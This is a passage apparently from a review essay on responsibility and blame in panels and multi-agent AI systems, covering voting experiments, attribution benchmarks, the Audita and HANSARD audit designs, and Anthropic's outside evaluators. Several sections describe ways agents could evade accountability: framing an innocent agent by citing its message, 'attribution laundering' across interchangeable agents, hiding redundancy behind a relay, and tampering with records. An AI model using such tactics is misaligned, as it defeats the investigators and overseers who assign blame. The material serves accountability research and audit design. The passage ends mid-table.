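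In their model, people judge a committee member by how important the vote was for the outcome and by what they can infer from it about the voter. Importance depends on the degree of responsibility and on how many votes contributed to the result. What people infer about the voter's character depends on how surprising the vote was. A Republican who supports a Democratic policy that the rest of the committee rejects must have had some reason of his own, so people learn more about him than about someone who votes with his party.

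In the first experiment, 40 participants rated how important and how surprising one member's vote was in each of 27 scenarios. The importance ratings correlated at 0.92 with the count and the number of contributing votes together, at 0.88 with the count alone, and at 0.54 with the number of votes alone. Participants rated a vote that passed a policy by itself 22 points more important, on a 100-point scale, than one of five votes that were all necessary, although the degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases.

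Another 208 participants rated responsibility itself, over 170 scenarios. The full model correlated with their ratings at 0.77. Without surprise the figure was 0.76, and with surprise alone it was 0.29, so responsibility followed the causal role of a vote much more closely than what the vote revealed about the voter. The fitted equation was roughly

rating = 60 + 21.7 × surprise + 13.5 × degree of responsibility − 5.7 × number of contributing votes

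For approvals that surprise nobody, it gives these ratings on the panel:

| Votes | Degree of each approver | Shapley value of each approver | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, all approve | 1 | 1/5 | 45 |
| Rule B, all approve | 1/3 | 1/5 | 36 |
| Rule B, four approve | 1/2 | 1/4 | 44 |
| Rule B, three approve | 1 | 1/3 | 56 |
| Rule C, all approve | 1/5 | 1/5 | 34 |
| Rule C, one approves | 1 | 1 | 68 |

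People seem to combine the count with something like a share. After a unanimous vote, moving from rule C to rule A raises the predicted rating by only 11 points, although it raises the degree from 1/5 to 1. Under rule B, an approver's rating rises by 20 points when two of her colleagues block, and more than half of that increase comes from having fewer fellow approvers. Giving every reviewer a veto would therefore raise the responsibility the public assigns to each of them by less than the count implies, and a large panel might still seem to dilute responsibility.

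Participants also assigned more responsibility to members who voted for a policy that passed than to members who voted against one that failed. Langenhoff and colleagues connect this with a common tendency to judge acts more harshly than omissions. If this tendency applies to review panels, reviewers can expect milder judgments for blocking a useful system than for approving a harmful one. This gives them a reason to be cautious regardless of the size of either harm.

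These policies had little moral content. In a third experiment, Langenhoff and colleagues told some participants that the committee was voting on whether to set all government documents in Arial, and others that it was voting on whether to reintroduce corporal punishment in schools. The policy always passed. Some of those who read about corporal punishment rated how responsible each supporter was for its introduction, and the rest rated how morally wrong the vote was. After exclusions, 236 participants remained.

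| Policy and question | Mean rating | Estimated effect of raising the degree from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Font, responsibility | 66 | 38 |
| Corporal punishment, responsibility | 78 | 9 |
| Corporal punishment, wrongfulness | 89 | 0 |

How close a vote came to deciding the outcome had a large effect on how responsible people held the voter for the font. The effect was much smaller for corporal punishment, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Closeness had no effect on how wrong people thought the vote was. So a reviewer who says that her block would have changed nothing may persuade people that she was less responsible for the release, but she is unlikely to persuade them that approving it was all right.

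Langenhoff and colleagues did not find the difference between the two policies again in a fourth experiment, for which they registered their predictions in advance. Fifty participants each judged 24 votes on policies that ranged from harmless to very bad. A vote's importance affected judgments of responsibility as much when the policy was bad as when it was neutral. The wording may explain the different results. The earlier question was about responsibility for corporal punishment "being introduced in schools", whereas the later one was about responsibility for "the policy passing", which sounds more like a question about causes. Answers to a survey about a panel could similarly depend on whether the question was about responsibility for the release or for the injury.

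The fourth experiment confirmed the difference between responsibility and wrongfulness. Importance predicted responsibility far better than surprise did, and the reverse was true of wrongfulness. Two votes were always enough to pass the policy, and each extra vote lowered the perceived importance of the others by less than the one before. The fitted curve, which uses the degree of responsibility, falls from 88 with two votes in favor to 55 with three, 44 with four and 39 with five. It fit the ratings better than a straight line did. This gives some support to a measure that falls quickly at first and then levels off, but many formulas have that shape, including one that halves the degree with each additional change.

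Participants also differed from one another. In the final comparison, which covers the responsibility ratings of 49 participants, importance alone best explained the ratings of 31, importance with surprise those of 11, and surprise alone those of two. Neither predictor helped explain the ratings of the other five. A model can therefore correlate highly with average ratings even though some people follow a different rule or no consistent rule.

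Because the model uses surprise, it assigns less responsibility to a reviewer who approves everything than to a normally careful colleague who makes the same mistake, since people learn nothing new about a reviewer from an approval they expected. Langenhoff and colleagues notice this problem and suggest that people might instead compare a vote with what a reasonable person would have done, in which case a bad habit would be no excuse. Their experiments showed only one vote by each committee member, so the results don't establish which comparison people make. Halpern's ranking by normality also leaves open which comparison to use.

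Gerstenberg is an author of all the studies described so far, and Halpern is an author of the one on committees. The agreement between the studies would be stronger evidence if other laboratories had found it too, though the shared authorship is no reason to distrust the data. Engl (2022), an economist at the University of Regensburg, offers some outside support. In a laboratory experiment, a formal notion of causal responsibility predicted how responsible people thought others were. Engl also found that the notion could explain patterns of reward and punishment in groups that existing economic theories of fairness do not explain well.

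### When one of the parties is an AI system

A person and an AI system often share a task unequally, unlike the members in committee experiments, who are people with equal votes. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a simulated commute in which a commuter, Jane, and an AI driver share a car. Jane knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where traffic is congested. At some point, the AI asks Jane whether she wants to drive the rest of the way or let it drive. They arrive late in all 16 trips, and 50 participants rated how responsible Jane and the AI each were on a scale from 0 to 100.

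The trips came in pairs that differed only in a detail elsewhere on the map. The other choice of driver would have got them to work on time in one trip of each pair but not in the other, so a but-for test gives opposite answers. Participants rated Jane only 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have got them there on time, and the 95% interval, from −0.8 to 13.8, includes zero.

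A counterfactual model that also includes how reasonable the other choice would have seemed at the time fit ratings of Jane well, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long she had driven. For the AI, the driving-time model fit better, at 0.96 compared with 0.64, although ratings of the AI varied little between trips. Participants therefore seem to have judged Jane by her decision and the AI by how much of the driving it did. If the same is true of review panels, people may judge an AI reviewer more by how many files it handled than by whether its block would have stopped a release.

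Individual participants again differed widely. The full counterfactual model best explained Jane's ratings overall but was the best fit for only 3 of the 50 participants, while driving time was the best fit for 21. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues found in *Actual or counterfactual?* that people judging collaborators consider both the effort each made and the effort each could have made, whereas language models rely mainly on force.

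People's answers also depend heavily on which sense of "responsible" the question uses. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) asked people about human and AI advisers in bail decisions. Participants assigned tasks, authority, power and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but they assigned causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability about equally to both. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems cannot have duties, participants were wrong to blame them, and the ratings are not evidence against this.

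People also do not consistently blame AI systems more or less than humans. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews studies in which participants held an AI system more responsible than a person in everyday collaboration, judged the two about equally responsible in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision. It also reports a finding that people who see an AI system as having a mind blame it more and hold the human less accountable. If that finding holds, a company that introduces its AI reviewer as a colleague with a name and opinions may reduce the blame its human reviewers receive.

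### Punishing and avoiding the decisive vote

Giving a rating costs nothing, so experiments with money help show whether people also act on such judgments. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2015), Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy formed groups of six. Three members voted in turn on whether to divide money equally among the whole group or unequally in favor of the voters. The other three could not vote but could punish individual voters afterwards by reducing their earnings.

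With a majority rule, the second vote for the unequal division decides the outcome. Recipients punished the voter who cast that decisive vote significantly more than others who had voted for the same division. The count does not predict this after a unanimous vote, since each of the three voters then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Jiang and Naumov's theory does not predict it either, because it makes the first two voters equally responsible at second order. Recipients apparently cared about when the outcome became certain.

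Some voters seemed to anticipate this. They avoided casting the decisive vote by leaving it to someone later in the order. On a panel that votes openly in turn, the second of three reviewers might similarly vote to block a system she wants released, expecting the third to approve it. Her vote would then look like a conscientious objection, and nobody could tell from the record that it was insincere.

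### Acting worse when others could prevent the harm

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech studied the effect of dividing a decision among several people. In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to receive money and have a mouse killed or to refuse the money and save the mouse. In the other, the members of each group of eight decided simultaneously, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed to the killing, which is rule C with eight reviewers.

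Significantly more people agreed to the killing in the groups. Participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech found a similar result in an experiment on charitable donations. A participant who expected at least one of the seven others to agree had reason to think that refusing would cost her the money without saving any mice. That expectation is usually correct. If half of people would agree when deciding alone, the chance that all seven others refuse is 1 in 128, even if being in a group has no effect on them.

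These participants behaved as if the right measure of their guilt were the difference they expected to make, which is how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree of blameworthiness before allowing for cost. The observers in Langenhoff and colleagues' experiment gave that difference no weight when they judged how wrong a vote was. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that people in a group may allow themselves an excuse that outsiders would not accept. Reviewers' conduct depends on how likely they think their own vote is to affect the outcome, so a company that wants to know whether its voting rule encourages careless approvals should not rely on how responsible its reviewers look to others.

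### Checking less when someone else also checks

A reviewer can also do harm without deciding to accept it, by reading less carefully. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring: Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye* (2018), Cymek had people supervise an automated process in a simulated control room, either alone or with a partner who was supposedly watching the same process. Those who thought they had a partner checked the automation less. Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing.

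The partner can also be a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. The people working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

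The two groups were otherwise similar. Both examined almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time and said that they had tried hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that those who followed the robot looked at the same areas with less attention. This is a problem for evaluating a review process by its records, because a log of which pages a reviewer opened and for how long could look perfect even if the reviewer had taken little in.

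Redundancy can still help if the loss of attention is small enough. Langenhoff and colleagues mention a study of real public conflicts in which at least one bystander helped in most cases, whatever the presence of others did to each individual's sense of responsibility. For a panel, the result depends on how many reviewers have to notice the flaw. The detection rates in the robot experiment were about 84% for people working alone and 66% for people working after the robot. Suppose that five reviewers detect a flaw independently at one rate or the other and block whenever they find it. The table gives the chance that the panel stops the release:

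| | Each detects 84% | Each detects 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Rule B | 97% | 78% |
| Rule C | 42% | 13% |

The loss of attention hardly matters under rule A, but under rule B five less attentive reviewers stop the flawed system less often than one attentive reviewer working alone, who would stop it 84% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because reading safety files differs from inspecting circuit boards and reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the reviewers all rely on the same summary, even rule A will give much less protection than the table suggests.

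Doing less because a colleague is better at the job is sometimes the right choice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes an experiment in which people classified signals with the help of an automated system. People contributed less and felt less responsible when the system was more accurate, and they contributed more when they were better at the task. A mathematical model broadly predicted these changes, except that less accurate participants with an accurate system overestimated their own ability and took on much more responsibility than was optimal. Participants judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves, so lower feelings of responsibility were not merely a way of excusing themselves.

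A reviewer can therefore rely on an AI system too much or too little, and a feeling of responsibility does not reliably indicate which. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested people overseeing a system with support software that let them choose from one, two, four or six actions. The number of actions affected the accuracy and speed of their decisions, but how responsible they rated themselves, the system and its developer did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. A company that gives its reviewers more options may therefore change the quality of their decisions without making them feel more responsible for the result.

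## Tests on groups of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents with one decision changed, so they can test claims about what would have happened as well as derive them from equations. The experiments so far use card games, school mathematics and a simulated factory, so we learn more from them about the measures of responsibility than about review panels.

### Blame in simulated teams

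Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider teams whose members act repeatedly, so one agent's choices affect the situations the others face. A team's loss is the gap between what it earned and the most it could have earned. They calculate how much of this loss each subgroup could have avoided if its members had acted as well as possible while the other agents acted as before. A blame rule turns these figures into an amount of blame for each agent.

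One of their tests is almost the five-reviewer panel. Four agents choose at the same time, the team earns a reward only if at least m of them choose the right action, and none of them does. This corresponds to a panel of four that needs m blocks and gets none. If the loss is 1, the rules assign these total amounts of blame to the four agents:

| Agents needed (m) | But-for rule | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
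|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The but-for rule assigns each agent the loss it could have avoided alone, so the total blame is either four times the loss or zero. Average participation, the paper's own proposal, divides the loss each subgroup could have avoided equally among its members, leaving out any agent who can never make a difference, and then averages over all subgroups. Like the degree of responsibility, an agent's blame under this method falls as more agents have to cooperate to avoid the loss.

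The Shapley value always divides the whole loss, but it can assign an agent more blame for making a better choice. Suppose an engineer is careless, and a reviewer can either trust him or recheck everything. Their project is worth 0 if she trusts him and 2 if she rechecks. With a careful engineer, it would be worth 10 if she trusted him but only 5 if she rechecked, because rechecking takes time. Her share of the blame is 1 if she trusts the careless engineer and 2.5 if she rechecks his work, even though rechecking is the better choice. Her share is higher because the calculation includes the case where the engineer reforms first, in which her rechecking would have wasted 5 units.

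Triantafyllou and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where one agent moved a piece around a grid and a second could override it for a penalty. The second agent's Shapley value was not at its lowest when it understood the first agent's habits accurately. They also proved that no rule can at once divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents who made no difference, and never blame an agent more for performing better. A court dividing damages can accept this, but a company that used Shapley values to reward its reviewers might discourage the checking it wants.

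### Agents that react to one another

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies Halpern's modified definition to agents who watch what the others do. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had still been there.

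They reject this result because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The same problem would arise if a developer saw which half of a system a reviewer was testing and hid a flaw in the other half. Under their own definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined case. The cause and its contingency together must also contain nothing unnecessary.

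To find out how often this matters, they simulated a card game between two teams of two players and analyzed 250 games that one team failed to win. In the version with six cards per player, that team made twelve choices per game. In at least half of those games, the modified definition counted two or more of these choices as causes when the first of the two requirements placed them in the contingency. The but-for test did the same for three or more choices in at least half of the games.

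Correcting such errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112% in the most affected game, depending on the measure. Chockler and Halpern's degree was the most sensitive to this correction, but removing superfluous causes and contingencies changed it in only one of the 250 games.

The 2022 paper also describes a way for agents to lower their own degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons a drink has a degree of 1 if he would not have tried again. If he would have tried again, preventing the death takes two changes, and his degree falls to 1/2. A reviewer who approved a system could lower her degree in the same way if she would have approved it at a second vote after blocking it at the first. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting changes to the agent's own other actions.

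### One culprit and one step

Developers of groups of language-model agents usually want to know what to repair, which encourages them to look for a single mistake. The Who&When benchmark, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, has 184 logs of failed tasks. For each log, a method has to name the agent and the step that caused the failure. According to Du and Chen, the best methods in the original paper named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

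In these methods, a language model judges the log by reading it all at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. Du and Chen reran all three formats with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. The best format for naming the agent scored 51.1%, and a different format was best for naming the step, at 33.7%. The step score is more than twice the original, so a single score from this benchmark is weak evidence about language models in general.

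Asking which agent was the culprit may also be a poor question. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others, such as a verifier, stayed silent throughout the decisive error, and the benchmark labeled another agent as the culprit. That silence may not matter to an engineer fixing the error, but someone assigning responsibility would want to know why the silent agent did nothing, just as they would ask about a reviewer who approved a flawed system without reading the file.

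This figure does not show that the verifiers were causes. Du and Chen inferred the verifiers' duties from their role names, and nobody can rerun these logs to see whether an objection would have prevented the failure.

### From a signed record to a verdict

Du and Chen propose Audita, a system that starts keeping records before anything goes wrong. Every message between agents carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it is based on, and a statement of the effect it should have. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages with a code that no longer matches if anyone alters them. The manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and others each keep a copy of the code. Investigators can then distinguish messages that pass every check from those that fail a check and those that are missing.

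An investigator defines the harm, such as a robot coming within half a meter of a person, and the system traces the cited messages backward from it. A gate then removes any command whose effect never reached the outcome. Suppose that two planning agents each order a robot to speed up, but a safety lock keeps the second order from having any effect. The transcripts would look the same if both orders had worked, so a judge who reads only the transcripts cannot tell the two cases apart. The gate serves the same purpose as the variable that records whose rock hit the bottle in the Suzy and Billy case.

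The remaining commands receive a grade based on the modified definition. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, also counts as a variable. In all the scenarios Du and Chen tested, no variable has to be held at its actual value, so the grade is 1 divided by the size of the joint cause. The dispute over whether 1/(k + 1) fits the modified definition therefore does not affect their results.

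If both orders to speed up worked and either was enough, each planner has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the agent that passed the orders on and the robot that obeyed them each have a degree of 1, because removing either one would have prevented the harm. On the panel under rule B, an employee who publishes the system once the votes are in also has a degree of 1, while each of the five reviewers who approved it has 1/3. The degree alone would make agents that merely relayed a message look like the main culprits, so the system marks them as conduits.

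Next, the system reruns the incident with the proposed cause changed and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount. Finally, it follows the law of negligence and gives separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm, and includes the grade in the finding on causation.

An agent is culpable only if it both breached a duty and caused the harm. A planner that skipped a required review is in breach, but if a safety lock made its order harmless, the planner did not cause the harm. If a worker walks in front of a moving robot and a supervising agent fails to halt the robot, the order to move and the failure to halt are both causes, but only the supervising agent is in breach.

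### What a rerun can establish

A replay is exact only if the investigator controls everything that affects the result. In their experiments, Du and Chen fixed the model, its settings and the source of its random numbers. They also ran one replay at a time, because processing several at once can slightly change the arithmetic.

When a model runs on someone else's servers, an investigator can only run both versions many times and compare how often the harm occurs. Du and Chen give a formula for how large the observed difference must be. To keep the chance of wrongly reporting a cause below 5%, the observed drop in risk must exceed the required amount by about 30 percentage points with 100 runs of each version, and by about 9 points with 1,000. Small contributions to a harm therefore take many runs to confirm. Sardianos and colleagues add that a provider may change a model without telling anyone,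 and reruns may then not show how the old model would have behaved. They consider when replay is valid to be the largest gap in their proposal.

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that randomness causes a deeper problem. Suppose an AI reviewer approves a system 80% of the time after reading one summary and 50% of the time after reading another. It read the first and approved. If it had read the second on this occasion instead, the chance that it would have approved could be anything from 37.5% to 62.5%, since the approval rates are consistent with any figure in that range. Rerunning the model on the second summary with the same random numbers gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on how the software converts those numbers into words. Averaging over many reruns avoids this, but it measures how much switching summaries lowers the risk in such cases, not what would have happened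 in this one.

### Joint causes in a simple task

Du and Chen tested their system on a group of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted errors and looked at cases where a single one led to a wrong final answer.

The researchers had expected few of these failures to have joint causes, but a solver and the aggregator were joint causes in nearly all of them. The paper gives a range of 95–98%, but its counts for the three sets of problems are 56 of 57 (98%), 43 of 47 (91%) and 39 of 41 (95%), or 95% overall.

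This result probably depends on the design of the group. If the aggregator must take the majority answer, for example, one wrong solver cannot produce a wrong result unless the aggregator also breaks that rule, so most failures with one planted error will involve the aggregator. The finding is a good reason not to name only the solver as the cause in a group like this, but it does not show how common joint causes are elsewhere.

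The next table compares the methods on the same task. The error is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility that a method assigned and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Testing one agent's contribution at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its findings on duty | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the answers to the problems | 0.170 |
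| Audita, not given the answers | 0.159 |

The third row shows that without the findings on duty, the system does no better than testing one contribution at a time, which is in effect the but-for test. Its advantage here came from information about what each agent was supposed to do, not from grading causes more finely.

The "correct" degrees also favor the system, because Du and Chen calculated them with their own graded standard, which assigns no culpability to an agent that followed its duties. They say the Shapley value they used doesn't account for duty, so applying it only to agents in breach might close much of the gap. The system does slightly better without the answers to the problems for the same reason. If it has the answers, it can treat an honest mistake as a breach, which their standard does not do.

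Audita's lead over the Shapley value also depends on the model. With the smallest model tested, Audita had the larger error, 0.111 against 0.041. These results come from a preprint and are for school mathematics problems, which have answers that anyone can check, unlike most questions about whether an AI system is safe to release.

### Accidents with no culprit and agents that did nothing

In a second set of tests, set in a simulated factory, Audita matched the correct degrees of responsibility exactly in every type of incident. Du and Chen computed those degrees with separate code but from the same definitions, so the match shows that the program works as intended but does not show that the definitions are right.

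In some incidents no agent was responsible, but the language-model judges named one in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". In another 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because an agent had not sent the required order to halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless their list of candidates included the agent that had stayed silent. An investigator who considers only people who did something could make the same mistake and overlook a reviewer who let a deadline pass.

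Du and Chen based these incidents on 42 public records of accidents with robots. In eleven of the accidents, someone omitted a safeguard they had a duty to provide. None was overdetermined. Whenever several failures contributed, each was necessary for the harm, as under rule A. Du and Chen therefore took their overdetermined cases from law and philosophy. The sample is small and comes from industry, and accident investigators may stop once they have one sufficient explanation. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that cases like those under rules B and C are common outside committees.

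The exact calculation also slows down as the number of possible causes grows. It took about one second with eight causes and 62 seconds with fourteen, roughly doubling with each added cause. At that rate, twenty causes would take more than an hour and thirty about seven weeks. The exact calculation is practical for panels with a few reviewers, but large groups of agents would need an approximation.

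### Who decides what counts as a breach

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that writes its own list of duties therefore has a lot of control over which of its agents can be found culpable. A reviewer who reads a file and misses a flaw has done nothing wrong if the only duty was to read the file, but may be in breach if the duty was to test for that type of flaw. Du and Chen conclude that a verdict must always state the standard it is based on. It also seems important for the standard to be set before the incident by someone other than the agents it covers.

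Du and Chen prove that, where honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on an agent's own record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused the harm. The two goals conflict when a careful reviewer overlooks a flaw, because that reviewer belongs to both groups.

The findings on duty still help protect innocent agents, because one agent can deliberately raise another's degree of responsibility. Suppose an agent waits for a message from a colleague who is following all the rules, then issues a harmful command that cites it. If the agent would have behaved well without the message, the harm would not have happened without it, so the colleague has a degree of 1. A degree of 1 is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. Du and Chen staged 600 incidents with this attack and a related one. The innocent agent's degree rose to 1 in all of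 them, but the system never found that agent culpable. Du and Chen designed the attacks to match their theorems, so other attacks might succeed.

### Spreading an act over many agents

Sardianos and colleagues worry about the opposite strategy, which they call "attribution laundering". The steps of a harmful plan can be divided among interchangeable agents so that none of them is a but-for cause. They propose investigating such cases with HANSARD, a design that nobody has yet built or tested.

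It includes a number called the synergy residual. Let v(S) be how much the probability of harm would fall if the agents in group S had not acted, while everyone else remained free to respond. Then

synergy residual = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)] / v(all agents)

In a redundant pair, where either agent alone could cause the harm, only removing both agents prevents it, so the residual is (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. In a serial pair, where the second agent completes what the first began, removing either prevents the harm, so the residual is (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. If each member of a redundant pair would cause the harm alone only 80% of the time, removing one lowers the risk by 0.2, and the residual is 0.6.

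Applied to the five-reviewer panel, with a missing approval counted as a block, the formula gives:

| Votes | Effect of removing one approver | Synergy residual | Degree of each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, all approve | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Rule B, all approve | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rule B, two block | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Rule C, all approve | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |

The residual shows whether the harm came from the combination of agents when no single one was decisive. In a case like rule B, it gives investigators a reason to continue after hearing "none of us made a difference." But it cannot distinguish rule B from rule C. It is also not evidence of intent, because an honest panel that needs several blocks has a residual of 1 whenever everyone misses a flaw.

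Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves when a group is partly redundant and partly serial. Such groups could be a serious weakness of the measure. In the example of the two planners, either planner's order to speed up was enough to cause the harm. If one agent passes on their orders and one robot carries them out, removing the agent or the robot prevents the harm, but removing a single planner does not. The residual for all four is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, the same as for a serial pair. Someone could therefore hide the redundancy by adding a relay. An investigator could calculate the residual for the planners alone, but would first have to suspect them.

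HANSARD would also raise an alarm while the agents are still working if a planned action depends on several interchangeable agents and no single one is necessary. Engineers build systems this way so that they keep running when a part fails. The alarm might therefore sound constantly, and Sardianos and colleagues do not yet know where to set the threshold.

They also set stricter standards of evidence than Du and Chen do. Because the agents under suspicion may influence the record, software outside their control would log every model call, tool use, message, memory change and task delegation. Numbering the entries would reveal gaps. An agent's explanation of its own behavior would not count as evidence of a cause, and a search that found no cause would not clear anyone. An investigator could claim causation only if reruns supported the claim, and could name a responsible person or company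 only if independent records from different organizations agreed. A company that keeps the only log of its reviewers' work could not meet the last condition.

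## AI safety approvals and incidents with several reviewers

Unlike the members of the five-reviewer panel, many of the people and organizations that check a new AI model have no vote. They test the model, tell the company what they found and perhaps publish it, and then the company decides whether to release the model. Whether such a reviewer's silence was a cause of a harmful release depends on what the company would have done if the reviewer had objected.

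### Who reviews Anthropic's models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its safety rules in a Responsible Scaling Policy. A log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that several people and bodies have a part in reviewing its models. Since February 2026, the policy has involved publishing Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Since April, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and it has the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it or make an informal inquiry. According to the log, Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

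We cannot tell from a job title whose decision prevails in a disagreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since replaced by later versions, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. To judge how responsible that officer was for a harmful release, we would need to know whether the officer could have stopped it over the chief executive's objection.

Outside evaluators also take part. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and government institutes in the United States and Britain test its systems and give feedback. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

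- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. METR is in this tier.

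These powers let reviewers inspect, object and sometimes publish, but not stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

Timing can limit a reviewer as much as a lack of power can. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released in February. In May, METR (2026) objected that a second report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from that model or a weaker one automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

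An evaluator who starts work only after a model's release could not have prevented the release, so their degree of responsibility for it is 0. They could still be pivotal for a later decision, such as whether to withdraw the model.

### Vetoes and advice

In a chain of vetoes, every reviewer has to approve before the company can release the system:

R = V1 × V2 × … × Vn

This is rule A, so each reviewer who approves a flawed system has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether the reviewers vote at the same time or in turn.

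For an adviser, let A be 1 if she raises no objection and 0 if she objects. Let D be 1 if the executive in charge goes ahead. If the executive would have followed her objection, and had no other reason to stop, the equations are

D = A and R = D

Her silence has a degree of responsibility of 1, just as if she had held a veto. The executive's decision also has a degree of 1, because the executive could have stopped the release without any advice. If nobody warned the executive, that may lower the executive's degree of blame, but not the degree of responsibility.

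If the executive would have overruled the adviser, D is 1 whatever she does. A then has no effect on the release under any contingency, so her degree of responsibility is 0 and the executive's is 1. The degrees are the same if she objected and the executive went ahead anyway.

This treats the executive's refusal to listen as part of the background. Suppose we add a variable L, which is 1 if the executive would heed an objection and 0 if not:

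D = 1 − L × (1 − A)

This case has the same structure as the rental car with defective brakes. Raising an objection that nobody would heed is like pressing a brake pedal that does nothing. If the adviser stays silent and the executive would not have listened, her silence becomes pivotal once L changes to 1, meaning the executive would listen, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2 rather than 0.

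| Structure, with a flawed system released | Silent adviser or approving reviewer | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of vetoes | 1 | no separate decision |
| Adviser whose objection would have been followed | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser whose objection would have been overruled | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with willingness to listen as a variable | 1/2 | 1 |

A degree of responsibility of 0 seems right for an adviser whose company regularly overrules its advisers, because her silence made no difference given how the company actually behaved. A degree of 1/2 is easier to defend where the executive could have decided either way. In both cases, an adviser who was supposed to report the flaw and did not has neglected her duty.

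Advisers rarely know in advance whether anyone will listen. Suppose an adviser is sure of the flaw and thinks there is a 30% chance that the executive will listen. If the model treats the executive's attitude as part of the background, her degree of blame for staying silent is 0.3. If the attitude is a variable in the model, her responsibility is 1 if the executive would have listened and 1/2 if not, so her degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.65.

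The right to publish gives an evaluator another way to stop a release. Suppose an executive would ignore a private objection but give in to a public one. An evaluator in Anthropic's second or third tier who had found the flaw in time could then have stopped the release by publishing, so their degree of responsibility for staying silent is 1. An evaluator in the first tier needs permission to publish, and if the company would have refused it, their degree is 0. A company that controls what its evaluators publish can therefore reduce their responsibility without reducing its own.

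Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR, but made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and did not alter their conclusions.

### What one more reviewer changes

If a single reviewer with a veto approves a flawed system, her degree of responsibility is 1. The table shows what it would have been with a second reviewer who also raised no objection.

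| Second reviewer | Equation for release | First reviewer's degree | Second reviewer's degree |
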